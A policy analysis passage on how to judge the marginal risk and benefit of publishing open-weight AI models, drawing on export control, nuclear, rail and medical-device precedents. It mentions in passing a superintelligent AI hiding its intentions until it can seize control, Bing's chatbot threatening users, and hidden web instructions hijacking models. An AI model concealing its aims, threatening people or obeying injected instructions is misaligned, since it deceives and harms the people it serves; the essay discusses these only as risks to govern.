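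GAMAB also assumes that the new system does much the same job as the old one. A new metro line often takes passengers from older lines, buses or cars, but a new open model doesn't remove older models from anyone's computer. Even a model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor can therefore add risk when criminals use the two together. The principle doesn't cap total harm either. If a new line is as safe per journey as the old one but attracts many people who would otherwise have stayed home, yearly deaths will rise.

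### Medical devices: drift through chains of comparison

Most new medical devices that need review before sale in the United States go through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the new device's technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

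A predicate may itself have reached the market through a comparison with an earlier device. The chain can go back to devices sold before Congress passed the modern rules in 1976. Many of those devices never had to prove that they were safe. Small differences can then build up. If the first device fails in 2% of patients and each generation fails a tenth more often than the last, the failure rate after ten generations is about 5.2%. A trial of ordinary size could easily miss the difference between one generation and the next.

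The FDA cleared the ASR XL artificial hip without requiring a clinical trial, based on its similarity to earlier devices. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, traced this chain of comparisons back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of the earlier designs had gone out of use because they failed too often. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the hip in 2010, after data from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

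A manufacturer's recall doesn't stop others from using the recalled device as a predicate. The law excludes a device only if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found that it broke the law. For example, Boston Scientific recalled a surgical sling in 1999, but products that had cited it for comparison stayed on sale.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that clearance through this route doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept the route, which brings thousands of devices, most of them fairly simple, to market each year at much lower cost than full clinical trials would. In 2018 the agency reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and proposed encouraging manufacturers to choose newer ones.

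That reform suits devices because newer ones are usually safer, so a newer predicate sets a higher standard. It would have the opposite effect for open models, because the newest model is usually the most capable, and the next one would pass most easily when compared with it. A developer that always compares its model with last month's best open model is building the same kind of chain as the hip manufacturers, in which each step can add danger.

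### What the open-model test shares with these rules

| Test | Baseline | Permitted increase | Limit on the total | Who bears the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability | Comparable items the buyer can get from outside the US | Sales that leave the control no less effective | None as such, but single sales may not add up to defeat the control | Exporter starts with evidence, then Commerce investigates |
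| AI Diffusion Rule (withdrawn) | Best open model, for closed weights | Any closed model below that level | None | Exporter classifies its own model or asks the bureau |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | The plant's own current risk | Normally up to 10 in a million a year, or 1 in a million if the total is high | 100 in a million a year per plant for all but very small increases | Plant operator |
| GAMAB | A comparable existing system | None overall | None | Builder or operator |
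| 510(k) | An earlier device legally on the market | None in principle, though small differences can pass | None | Manufacturer |
| Marginal risk of open models | Varies between users | Rarely stated as a number | Usually none | Disputed |

The marginal-risk test for open models most resembles the foreign-availability test in export control. Under both, a control is pointless if withholding the item would not change what a hostile person can do. But export rules define "comparable" and "available" and set a deadline by which an official must decide, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its own definitions and decides for itself whether its model passes.

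The test also shares the moving baseline that allowed medical devices to drift. 510(k) at least nominally requires a new device to be as safe as the old one, but the test for open models often has no such rule, and developers may accept a "small" or "not meaningful" increase in risk without giving a figure. The nuclear guide sets a numerical limit on added risk, lowers it when total risk is high, and calls for tracking earlier increases. Developers of open models do none of these things routinely, although a few advise one another to watch the trend.

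The older rules also require the exporter, plant operator, railway builder or device manufacturer to present evidence before regulators grant their requests. But for open models, NTIA made the federal government responsible for collecting and evaluating evidence while developers continued to publish. The 510(k) route shows that putting the burden on the manufacturer doesn't prevent drift if the comparison is weak.

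## Who must prove the risk, and with what evidence?

A developer can truthfully report "no evidence of marginal risk" whether it tested its open model and found little or never tested it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before concluding that its release wouldn't significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

Many open models seem to be released without adequate testing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation methods designed for closed models miss risks that come with open weights. They propose four practices to cover those risks and compare them with what developers did for open models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Of 37 model families, one followed all four practices and most followed none.

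That doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous, and some may be too weak to help an attacker much. But for most of these models, a clean record is poor evidence of safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the review, among other work, for the point that developers seldom run worst-case tests like OpenAI's on their open models. It adds that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously, so even a reassuring result like OpenAI's leaves some doubt.

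The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to show whether language models doubled a novice's chances of success or had no effect. On this evidence, an official who restricts models only after somebody shows uplift would not act, but one who requires developers to rule out a doubling before they publish would refuse permission.

| Evidence about the new model | Restrict only on shown harm | Publish only on shown safety | Follow a trigger fixed in advance |
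|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Publish | Withhold | Depends on what the rule says about missing tests |
| Tests too small to tell | Publish | Withhold | Depends on how much uncertainty the rule allows |
| Good tests, little added risk | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Good tests, large added risk | Restrict | Withhold | Restrict |

The rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is good. The burden of proof decides the outcome in the top two rows, where most open models of the past two years probably belong.

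### Three places to put the burden

GitHub told NTIA in 2024 that the evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". BSA, a software industry group, wanted officials to consider specific policies only as they came to understand the marginal risk better. The US Chamber of Commerce made a milder request, asking NTIA to focus on marginal risk because the amount of risk people will accept depends on context. In Microsoft's (2026) copy of the joint letter of July 2026, the signatories similarly argue that open models allow for protections tied to what is "real and demonstrated".

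The argument for making those who want restrictions prove the risk is that no developer can test for every harm someone might imagine. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them.

However, the rule rewards developers for not testing their models, because a thorough test may reveal a reason not to publish and a developer that runs no tests can go ahead. NTIA itself pointed out that evidence about a model often arrives only after its release.

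MIRI wanted developers to show safety first, and the Centre for Future Generations is close to that view. It supports open release of advanced models where people can manage the risks responsibly, but warns that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. Requiring developers to show safety gives the work to the party that has the model, the staff and the money. But nobody can prove that a model adds no risk, so officials have to decide how much added risk is too much and how certain a developer must be. If they require a trial with hundreds of participants, a large company can pay for it but a university group can't.

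European law already puts part of this burden on developers. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, according to Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. They want these evaluations to give meaningful information about risk without demanding too much of providers. Z.AI and Concordia AI note that the duties extend to open models that pose a systemic risk. In the United States, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review that apparently excludes open models, MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

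Other proposals would set the conditions for release before anyone knows which models they will affect. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust exemption so that leading laboratories can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. A laboratory would then have to publish a model that passed, whereas most proposals would only permit it to.

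Independent evaluators would have much to test, since most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The article describes a tracker from the company Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks, on which open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Much of this testing concerns whether a model serves its user reliably, for example whether hidden instructions on a web page can hijack it. An attacker's uplift over the tools already available has to be measured separately.

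### The dispute over evidence-based policy

By 2024 people were having the same argument about AI regulation in general. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Several members of Congress opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems.

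Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers had made a more careful version of the argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy", and they set milestones, including research on the marginal risk of AI for each type of danger.

Casper and colleagues say the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been reached. They add that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. A government that waits for this research to be finished could therefore wait indefinitely.

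Casper and colleagues mainly object that the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they find, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose, including ties to Meta and Databricks.

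They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. The comparison shows how people who want no regulation can benefit from such calls, but it is weaker as an argument about AI. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas the biological trials of AI have mostly been too small to settle the matter. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the 2024 article with care, though they don't make its argument wrong.

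The more useful part of the reply distinguishes "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 aims for process rules, such as registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

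The two sides' stated positions are not far apart. A ban on publishing weights is a substantive rule that commits a government to a lot, so both would want good evidence for it. A duty to test a model and publish the results is a process rule that commits a government to little, and Bommasani's group didn't set a high bar for such rules. Bommasani and Casper also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with others.

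A duty to pass the test before publishing would be more contentious. Casper and colleagues don't include one among their aims, and without it a developer could document a serious danger and release the model the next day. Two of their aims also do little for open models, because a developer can report on how people use its model, or describe how it would shut the model down, only while it still controls the model.

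### Why a mistaken release is different

Publishing weights is hard to undo. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI, which calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that wrongly holds a model back can publish it later, though the delay has drawbacks.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its new open model is harmless or dangerous. If it is harmless, each month of delay costs the people who would have used it $10 million. If it is dangerous, publishing it adds a net $25 million of harm a month for the two years until someone else would have published an equal model. Three months of testing would reveal which it is. The table gives the loss from each choice compared with the best choice in hindsight.

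| Choice | Loss if the model is harmless | Loss if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $0 | $600 million |
| Test for three months, then decide | $30 million | $0 |
| Wait three months without testing, then publish | $30 million | $525 million |

If there is a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now costs $60 million on average, testing first costs $27 million, and waiting without testing costs about $80 million. A delay is worth its cost only if it produces information or gives defenders time that they use.

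Testing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. If the developer could withdraw the model after three months of visible harm, as it could with a closed service, the mistake would cost $75 million, and testing first would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above about 29%. The two thresholds differ only because an open-weight release can't be reversed.

The gap shrinks if a rival is about to publish an equal model anyway. If the rival's model is four months away instead of two years, the dangerous release costs $100 million and the threshold is about 23%. The threshold falls sharply if the possible harm is larger. If publishing a dangerous model cost $60 billion, a one-in-2,000 chance that the model is dangerous would justify the three-month delay.

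The same arithmetic is a reason not to make every developer prove safety. If the chance of danger is 1%, testing costs about $30 million on average, while publishing now costs $6 million. For a small model well behind those already in circulation, a long test could do more harm than it prevents. An imperfect test is also worth less. A test that missed half of the dangerous models would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above about 8%.

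A mistaken restriction can also be hard to undo, especially when a government imposes it. Developers may move abroad or give up on open models, and businesses may build their products on foreign ones. The Manhattan Institute already describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open models. If a rule shuts American developers out for two years, lifting it won't automatically bring their customers back. A three-month delay is much easier to reverse than a ban of several years.

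### Triggers for testing again

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI and Concordia AI published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to settle some of these questions in advance. It sorts models into three zones before release. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions tuned for harm, and the developer can publish the model. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with protective measures, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. A model that crosses a red line stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again.

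Z.AI and Concordia AI describe four types of attacker, from ordinary users who download ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They warn against judging each type alone, because amateurs can use a model that professionals have altered. A developer that worries mainly about amateurs therefore still has to test for what the strongest group could extract.

A developer can no longer rely on an earlier test result once it makes a material change to how it trains, builds or releases the model. Otherwise, it could test one version and use the result for the next five.

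Only changes by the developer trigger a new test. But an unchanged model can become more harmful, for example when somebody publishes better software for running it as a hacking agent. The periodic reviews that Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend might catch the increased risk, but only after it had appeared.

Two honest developers could also put the same model in different zones, because Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend a "holistic judgment" that combines the model's abilities, the likely attackers, the conditions of use and society's capacity to cope. The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI would be classifying its own products.

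### Waiting for a first, limited harm

In August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended waiting for a first limited harm before restricting open models, mostly for political reasons. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first one, so campaigners who demand early restrictions would use up their goodwill and still fail. He thinks they should make such demands only where waiting would be too late. He doesn't claim that open models are safe, and he doubts that publishing them is sustainable in the long run.

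Alexander thinks waiting for signs of danger would be too late with a superintelligent AI that wants to seize control, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking is different because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. On biological weapons, he points out that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so that an anthrax mailing kills two people instead of one, and that governments would panic and act at that point.

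For hacking, it is reasonable to assume that small harms will come first. Attacks happen every day and vary widely in size, so an increase should cause modest losses before enormous ones. These early losses could still be hard to interpret, because the public often doesn't learn which model the attackers used. Model abilities can also jump, as those of the best closed models did in April 2026.

The assumption is much weaker for a contagious virus. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so a slightly better attack kills slightly more people. An engineered virus either starts an epidemic or fails. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the likely death toll is still zero, and the first visible harm may be an epidemic that kills millions. We can learn little about this risk from the median death toll of past attacks, which would be zero even if one attack in a hundred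 were catastrophic. Police might catch somebody preparing an attack, but that would be a warning about AI only if they found out that a model had helped.

Alexander acknowledges a related problem. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI help will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. To illustrate how much that would help, suppose that limited AI-assisted attacks happen independently of one another, once every four years on average, or three times as often if Alexander is right about frequency.

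| Time for AI help to grow from twofold to a thousandfold | Chance of a limited attack first, at one every four years | Chance at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 39% | 78% |
| Six months | 12% | 31% |

More frequent attacks make a warning more likely, but if progress is fast, the chance is still below a third. Even with a warning, the government would have to pass a ban before the six months ended.

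Alexander's other reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention. It may, but the response could be limited to hacking. When Moonshot and Tencent became more cautious in the autumn of 2026, it was their models' cyber abilities that they cut back.

He also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead of open ones, mainly when he discusses AI takeover. The lag in cyber abilities has already shrunk, and AISI warns that this gives defenders less time to prepare.

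People don't always act on a warning, either. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights made engineers too confident before it broke up in 1986. The accident commission found that hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying because nobody had been hurt. A failed biological attack that killed no one might get the same response.

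If Alexander is right about the politics, supporters of open models have their own reason to want testing before release. Transformer's article warns that "one misuse could end openness altogether", and Alexander expects much the same. But a ban passed in a panic would stop only unpublished models. If the model behind the first limited attack could also help a more skilled attacker start an epidemic, the ban would come too late to keep that model from anyone.

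## How should marginal risk be weighed against marginal benefit?

If a developer argues that its open model adds little risk because an equally good one is already available, the same reasoning implies that the model adds little benefit. Thieves and hospitals could both use the older model instead. NTIA recognised this in 2024 by applying its three conditions to benefits as well as risks.

The theft example can also include lawful users. Suppose 10,000 small firms do their bookkeeping with AI, and each would pay $1,200 a year for a closed model, $300 for an older open one, or $250 for the new release.

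| What people could use without the release | Harm the release adds a year | Savings the release adds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded closed models | $200,000 | $9.5 million |
| Older open models | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| A rival's equally good open model, at the same price | $0 | $0 |
| The same rival model, but 2,000 firms refuse to use it and stay with closed ones | $0 | $1.9 million |

The benefit and the harm have to come from the same row. Comparing the $9.5 million benefit in the first row with the $50,000 harm in the second gives a ratio of 190 to 1, but the correct ratios are 47.5 to 1 for the first row and 10 to 1 for the second. Databricks came close to this mistake when it told NTIA that "the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks", which compares all of the benefit with only the added risk. Using estimates of AI's overall value can lead to the same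 error. The Stanford working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that Americans get $172 billion in value from chatbots each year, but they would keep nearly all of that if a developer withheld one open model.

### Where the benefit is new and the capability isn't

In the last row, 2,000 firms don't trust the country the rival's model comes from, so they save $950 each once they have an alternative. The thieves gain nothing because they don't care who trained a model.

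Today, an American open model no better than China's Kimi K3 could be valuable to cautious organisations while giving criminals almost no additional help. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that banks, hospitals and public agencies need a supplier they can hold liable, and that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence. The Manhattan Institute cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The institute also says there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

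Some of the distrust is mistaken, though. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their queries to a Chinese model even if the model ran on the organisations' own servers. Correcting that belief would deliver part of the benefit without a new release.

Price is less useful for separating benefit from risk, because a cheaper model is also cheaper for thieves. New models aren't always cheaper. According to Taboga's figures, running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3, compared with $3,443 on the closed GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 on the older open model GLM-5.2. K3 gave people a more capable open model, but it didn't save money for anyone who was content with GLM-5.2.

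A new open model offers more privacy than closed models, but it adds much less over older open models, which people can already run on their own machines. NTIA's second condition reduces this benefit further, since models with fewer than ten billion parameters are the easiest to run privately. A larger model adds privacy only for work that smaller ones can't do.

### What the claimed benefits amount to

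Kapoor and colleagues list five benefits of open models: more innovation, more competition, faster science, greater transparency, and wider control over how models behave. The best measurements of these benefits are financial and bear on innovation and competition.

Nagle and Yue studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, which handles about 1% of the market for paid access to language models. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and open ones cost $0.23. For each week, they identified closed models with a cheaper open alternative that had better test scores, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. They applied the typical saving, about 71%, to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion, and concluded that customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

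That is the wrong figure for a decision about one more release. Customers could already have made those savings with existing models but chose not to, perhaps because switching is troublesome or because they trust established companies. Another cheap model wouldn't remove those reasons.

Nagle and Yue also estimated that open models were already saving their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, based on what those users would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This figure is much closer to a marginal benefit in NTIA's sense, but it covers all open models together, so a single release would usually account for only part of it.

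The smaller estimate is probably out of date. According to Taboga, the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. But traffic is a poor guide to value. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that open models do high-volume, lower-value work while customers pay more for closed models on important tasks. Nagle and Yue left out models that people run themselves or fine-tune, and they think the value of open models as a foundation for other work may exceed what they measured. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but he also produced the estimate least favorable to open models.

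Innovation is harder to measure. The Manhattan Institute reports that people have built 151,448 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, but that count doesn't measure how useful they were. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of the actor Ben Affleck, who used open models with his own data on a film project. Open models can be adapted more freely than closed ones, which is a benefit. But the marginal benefit of a new open model for such a project depends on whether the film would have been worse with an older one.

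In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build products on top of models but to change little among the developers of the most advanced ones, because few can afford the computing power. Later data partly supports this. Taboga estimates that weekly use of the four American laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even while their share of traffic shrank. Openness doesn't always favour challengers. In the economic model from *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a leading developer's openness makes both its own model and a rival's cheaper to adapt. Nagle and Yue found as many as 19 companies selling access to the same open model, so the first good open model at a given level may create much of the price competition by itself.

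There seems to be no comparable estimate of the benefits to science and transparency. The Centre for Future Generations wrote in February 2026 that studies of the economic impact of advanced open models were limited. It relied on indirect signs, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects that GitHub counted in 2024.

Scientists need weights to study how a model works inside, and sometimes to run experiments that a closed model's filters would block. Kapoor and colleagues mention a simulation of human behaviour that had to include toxic speech. Older open models are good enough for many such experiments, but not for studying an ability that only the newest models have. A developer could give the weights to vetted researchers, one of the options NTIA describes. That would provide some of the scientific benefit without public release, but the developer would choose who examines its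 work.

Unlike most benefits of open weights, transparency is renewed with each release, because inspecting Kimi K2 doesn't show what is wrong with Kimi K3. It therefore counts as a marginal benefit over closed access to the same model, even if a hundred older open models exist. But outsiders can't tell from the weights alone what data the developer used, and they learn about a model's flaws only if somebody looks for them.

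Wider control over how models behave is the benefit hardest to separate from the risk. A community that dislikes a company's idea of acceptable behaviour can change an open model's rules, and a criminal can remove its refusals in the same way. People can already do both with older open models, so a new release mainly gives them a more capable model to change.

### Putting benefits and risks on one scale

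NTIA's test for intervention weighed marginal risks against marginal benefits, but its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* describes quantifying them as "extremely difficult". In practice, an official would compare a rough estimate of savings with an even rougher estimate of harm.

Small benefits can accumulate, just as small risks do. Suppose ten releases each cut a firm's yearly AI bill by $95, together lowering it from $1,200 to $250. A regulator who dismissed each saving as trivial would have blocked all ten and cost each such firm $950 a year. If regulators track the total harm from a series of models, they should track the total benefit too.

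Companies that count benefits give themselves more discretion. GovAI quotes a clause in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework that lets the company adjust its recommended security levels if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The clause gives no method for judging this, and Google would be assessing the benefits of its own product.

Meta's framework, as GovAI described it in October 2025, weighs benefits only for models below its critical risk threshold, so in principle no benefit could justify releasing a model above it. This limit is weak in practice because it is hard for a model to fail Meta's test.

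GovAI points out a side effect of counting benefits. If Meta publishes a model with light protections because it expects large benefits, competitors that compare their own models with Meta's may weaken their protections too, even if their models offer no new benefit.

The argument for a hard limit is strongest for rare catastrophes, because no trial can measure their probability and a developer that wants to publish can always pick a low estimate. In the second row of the table, the release saves firms $500,000 and adds $50,000 of theft, so it looks worthwhile. Adding the earlier example's one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion attack raises the expected harm to about twice the benefit. If the chance is instead one in a hundred million, the release looks worthwhile again.

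A hard limit on dangerous abilities removes that choice, but it can also block a good release. Suppose that each year a biology model would save 1,000 lives through better medicine and cause an average of 100 deaths through misuse. A limit that ignores benefits would forbid its release. Supporters of the limit can reply that most of those lives don't depend on open weights, because medical researchers could use the same model through a monitored service. If closed access would save 950 of the 1,000 and monitoring would stop nearly all misuse, publishing the weights would save only 50 more lives and cause nearly all of the 100 deaths. This reply fails where closed services exclude the people who need the model, as they did when Hugging Face was investigating its break-in.

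The Manhattan Institute proposes an antitrust exemption in return for regular open releases of models that pass an evaluation. This trade falls between setting a limit and weighing risk against benefit case by case. The regular schedule is a benefit because businesses can't plan around occasional releases.

The institute wants these models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives but safe enough to publish, and it concedes that this range may be narrow. An American model that beats the Chinese ones at hacking as well as at customer service also gives criminals a new capability. The proposal works best if the American models match the Chinese ones in dangerous abilities and surpass them in reliability, security and trust. The modest drop in K3.1 Pro's hacking score suggests that it is hard to hold back dangerous abilities separately from other abilities.

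Some harms of restricting open models can't be measured in dollars. The Cato Institute argues that the greater danger at present is to innovation and liberty, because a government could interfere more easily with access to information if everyone depended on a few closed services. This is a serious objection to banning all open models, but a weaker one to delaying a single release, because people would keep the open models they already have.

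### Who gains and who is harmed

Even when the total favours a release, the people who gain and the people who are harmed may be different. In the second row of the table, 10,000 firms save $50 each and five theft victims lose $10,000 each. Economists often approve of a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Here $5 from each firm would be enough, but nobody collects it. Companies that sell access to open models could pay into a fund for victims, but people who run their own copies would contribute nothing, and no payment could make up for deaths in an epidemic.

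Small businesses may both benefit from open models and be harmed by them. A Linux Foundation survey that Meta commissioned, described in Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025), found that smaller businesses were adopting open AI at a higher rate than larger ones. The companies that Kimi K3 could attack by itself in the British and American government tests were also small, with weak defences. One small business might save on bookkeeping while another loses its customer records. Victims of other harms, such as fake nude pictures, get little or no benefit from open models.

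The gains are uneven too. *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, but half would have accepted $11.40 or less. The survey covered chatbots in general, so open models may differ, but it shows that the total gain can be large even when most people gain little. Taboga adds that only a minority of AI customers have the staff and equipment to turn published weights into a working service. The rest benefit mainly through lower prices.

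Lower prices also move money from one group to another. In the days around K3's release, shares in Z.AI fell by 35% and those in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, by 17%. Other news was affecting markets at the time, so K3 may not have caused the whole drop. When a customer saves $100 because a supplier cuts its profit margin, the supplier is $100 poorer. Society gains overall only if the work takes fewer resources or if lower prices let people do more of it.

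The benefits also appear sooner and more regularly than the harms. Firms see their savings every month, and a developer can count downloads on the first day. The extra deaths that Righetti estimates would come from rare epidemics, so a typical year would bring savings and none of those deaths. A developer that relies on the record so far will therefore tend to overstate the net benefit, and it has a commercial reason not to correct the error.
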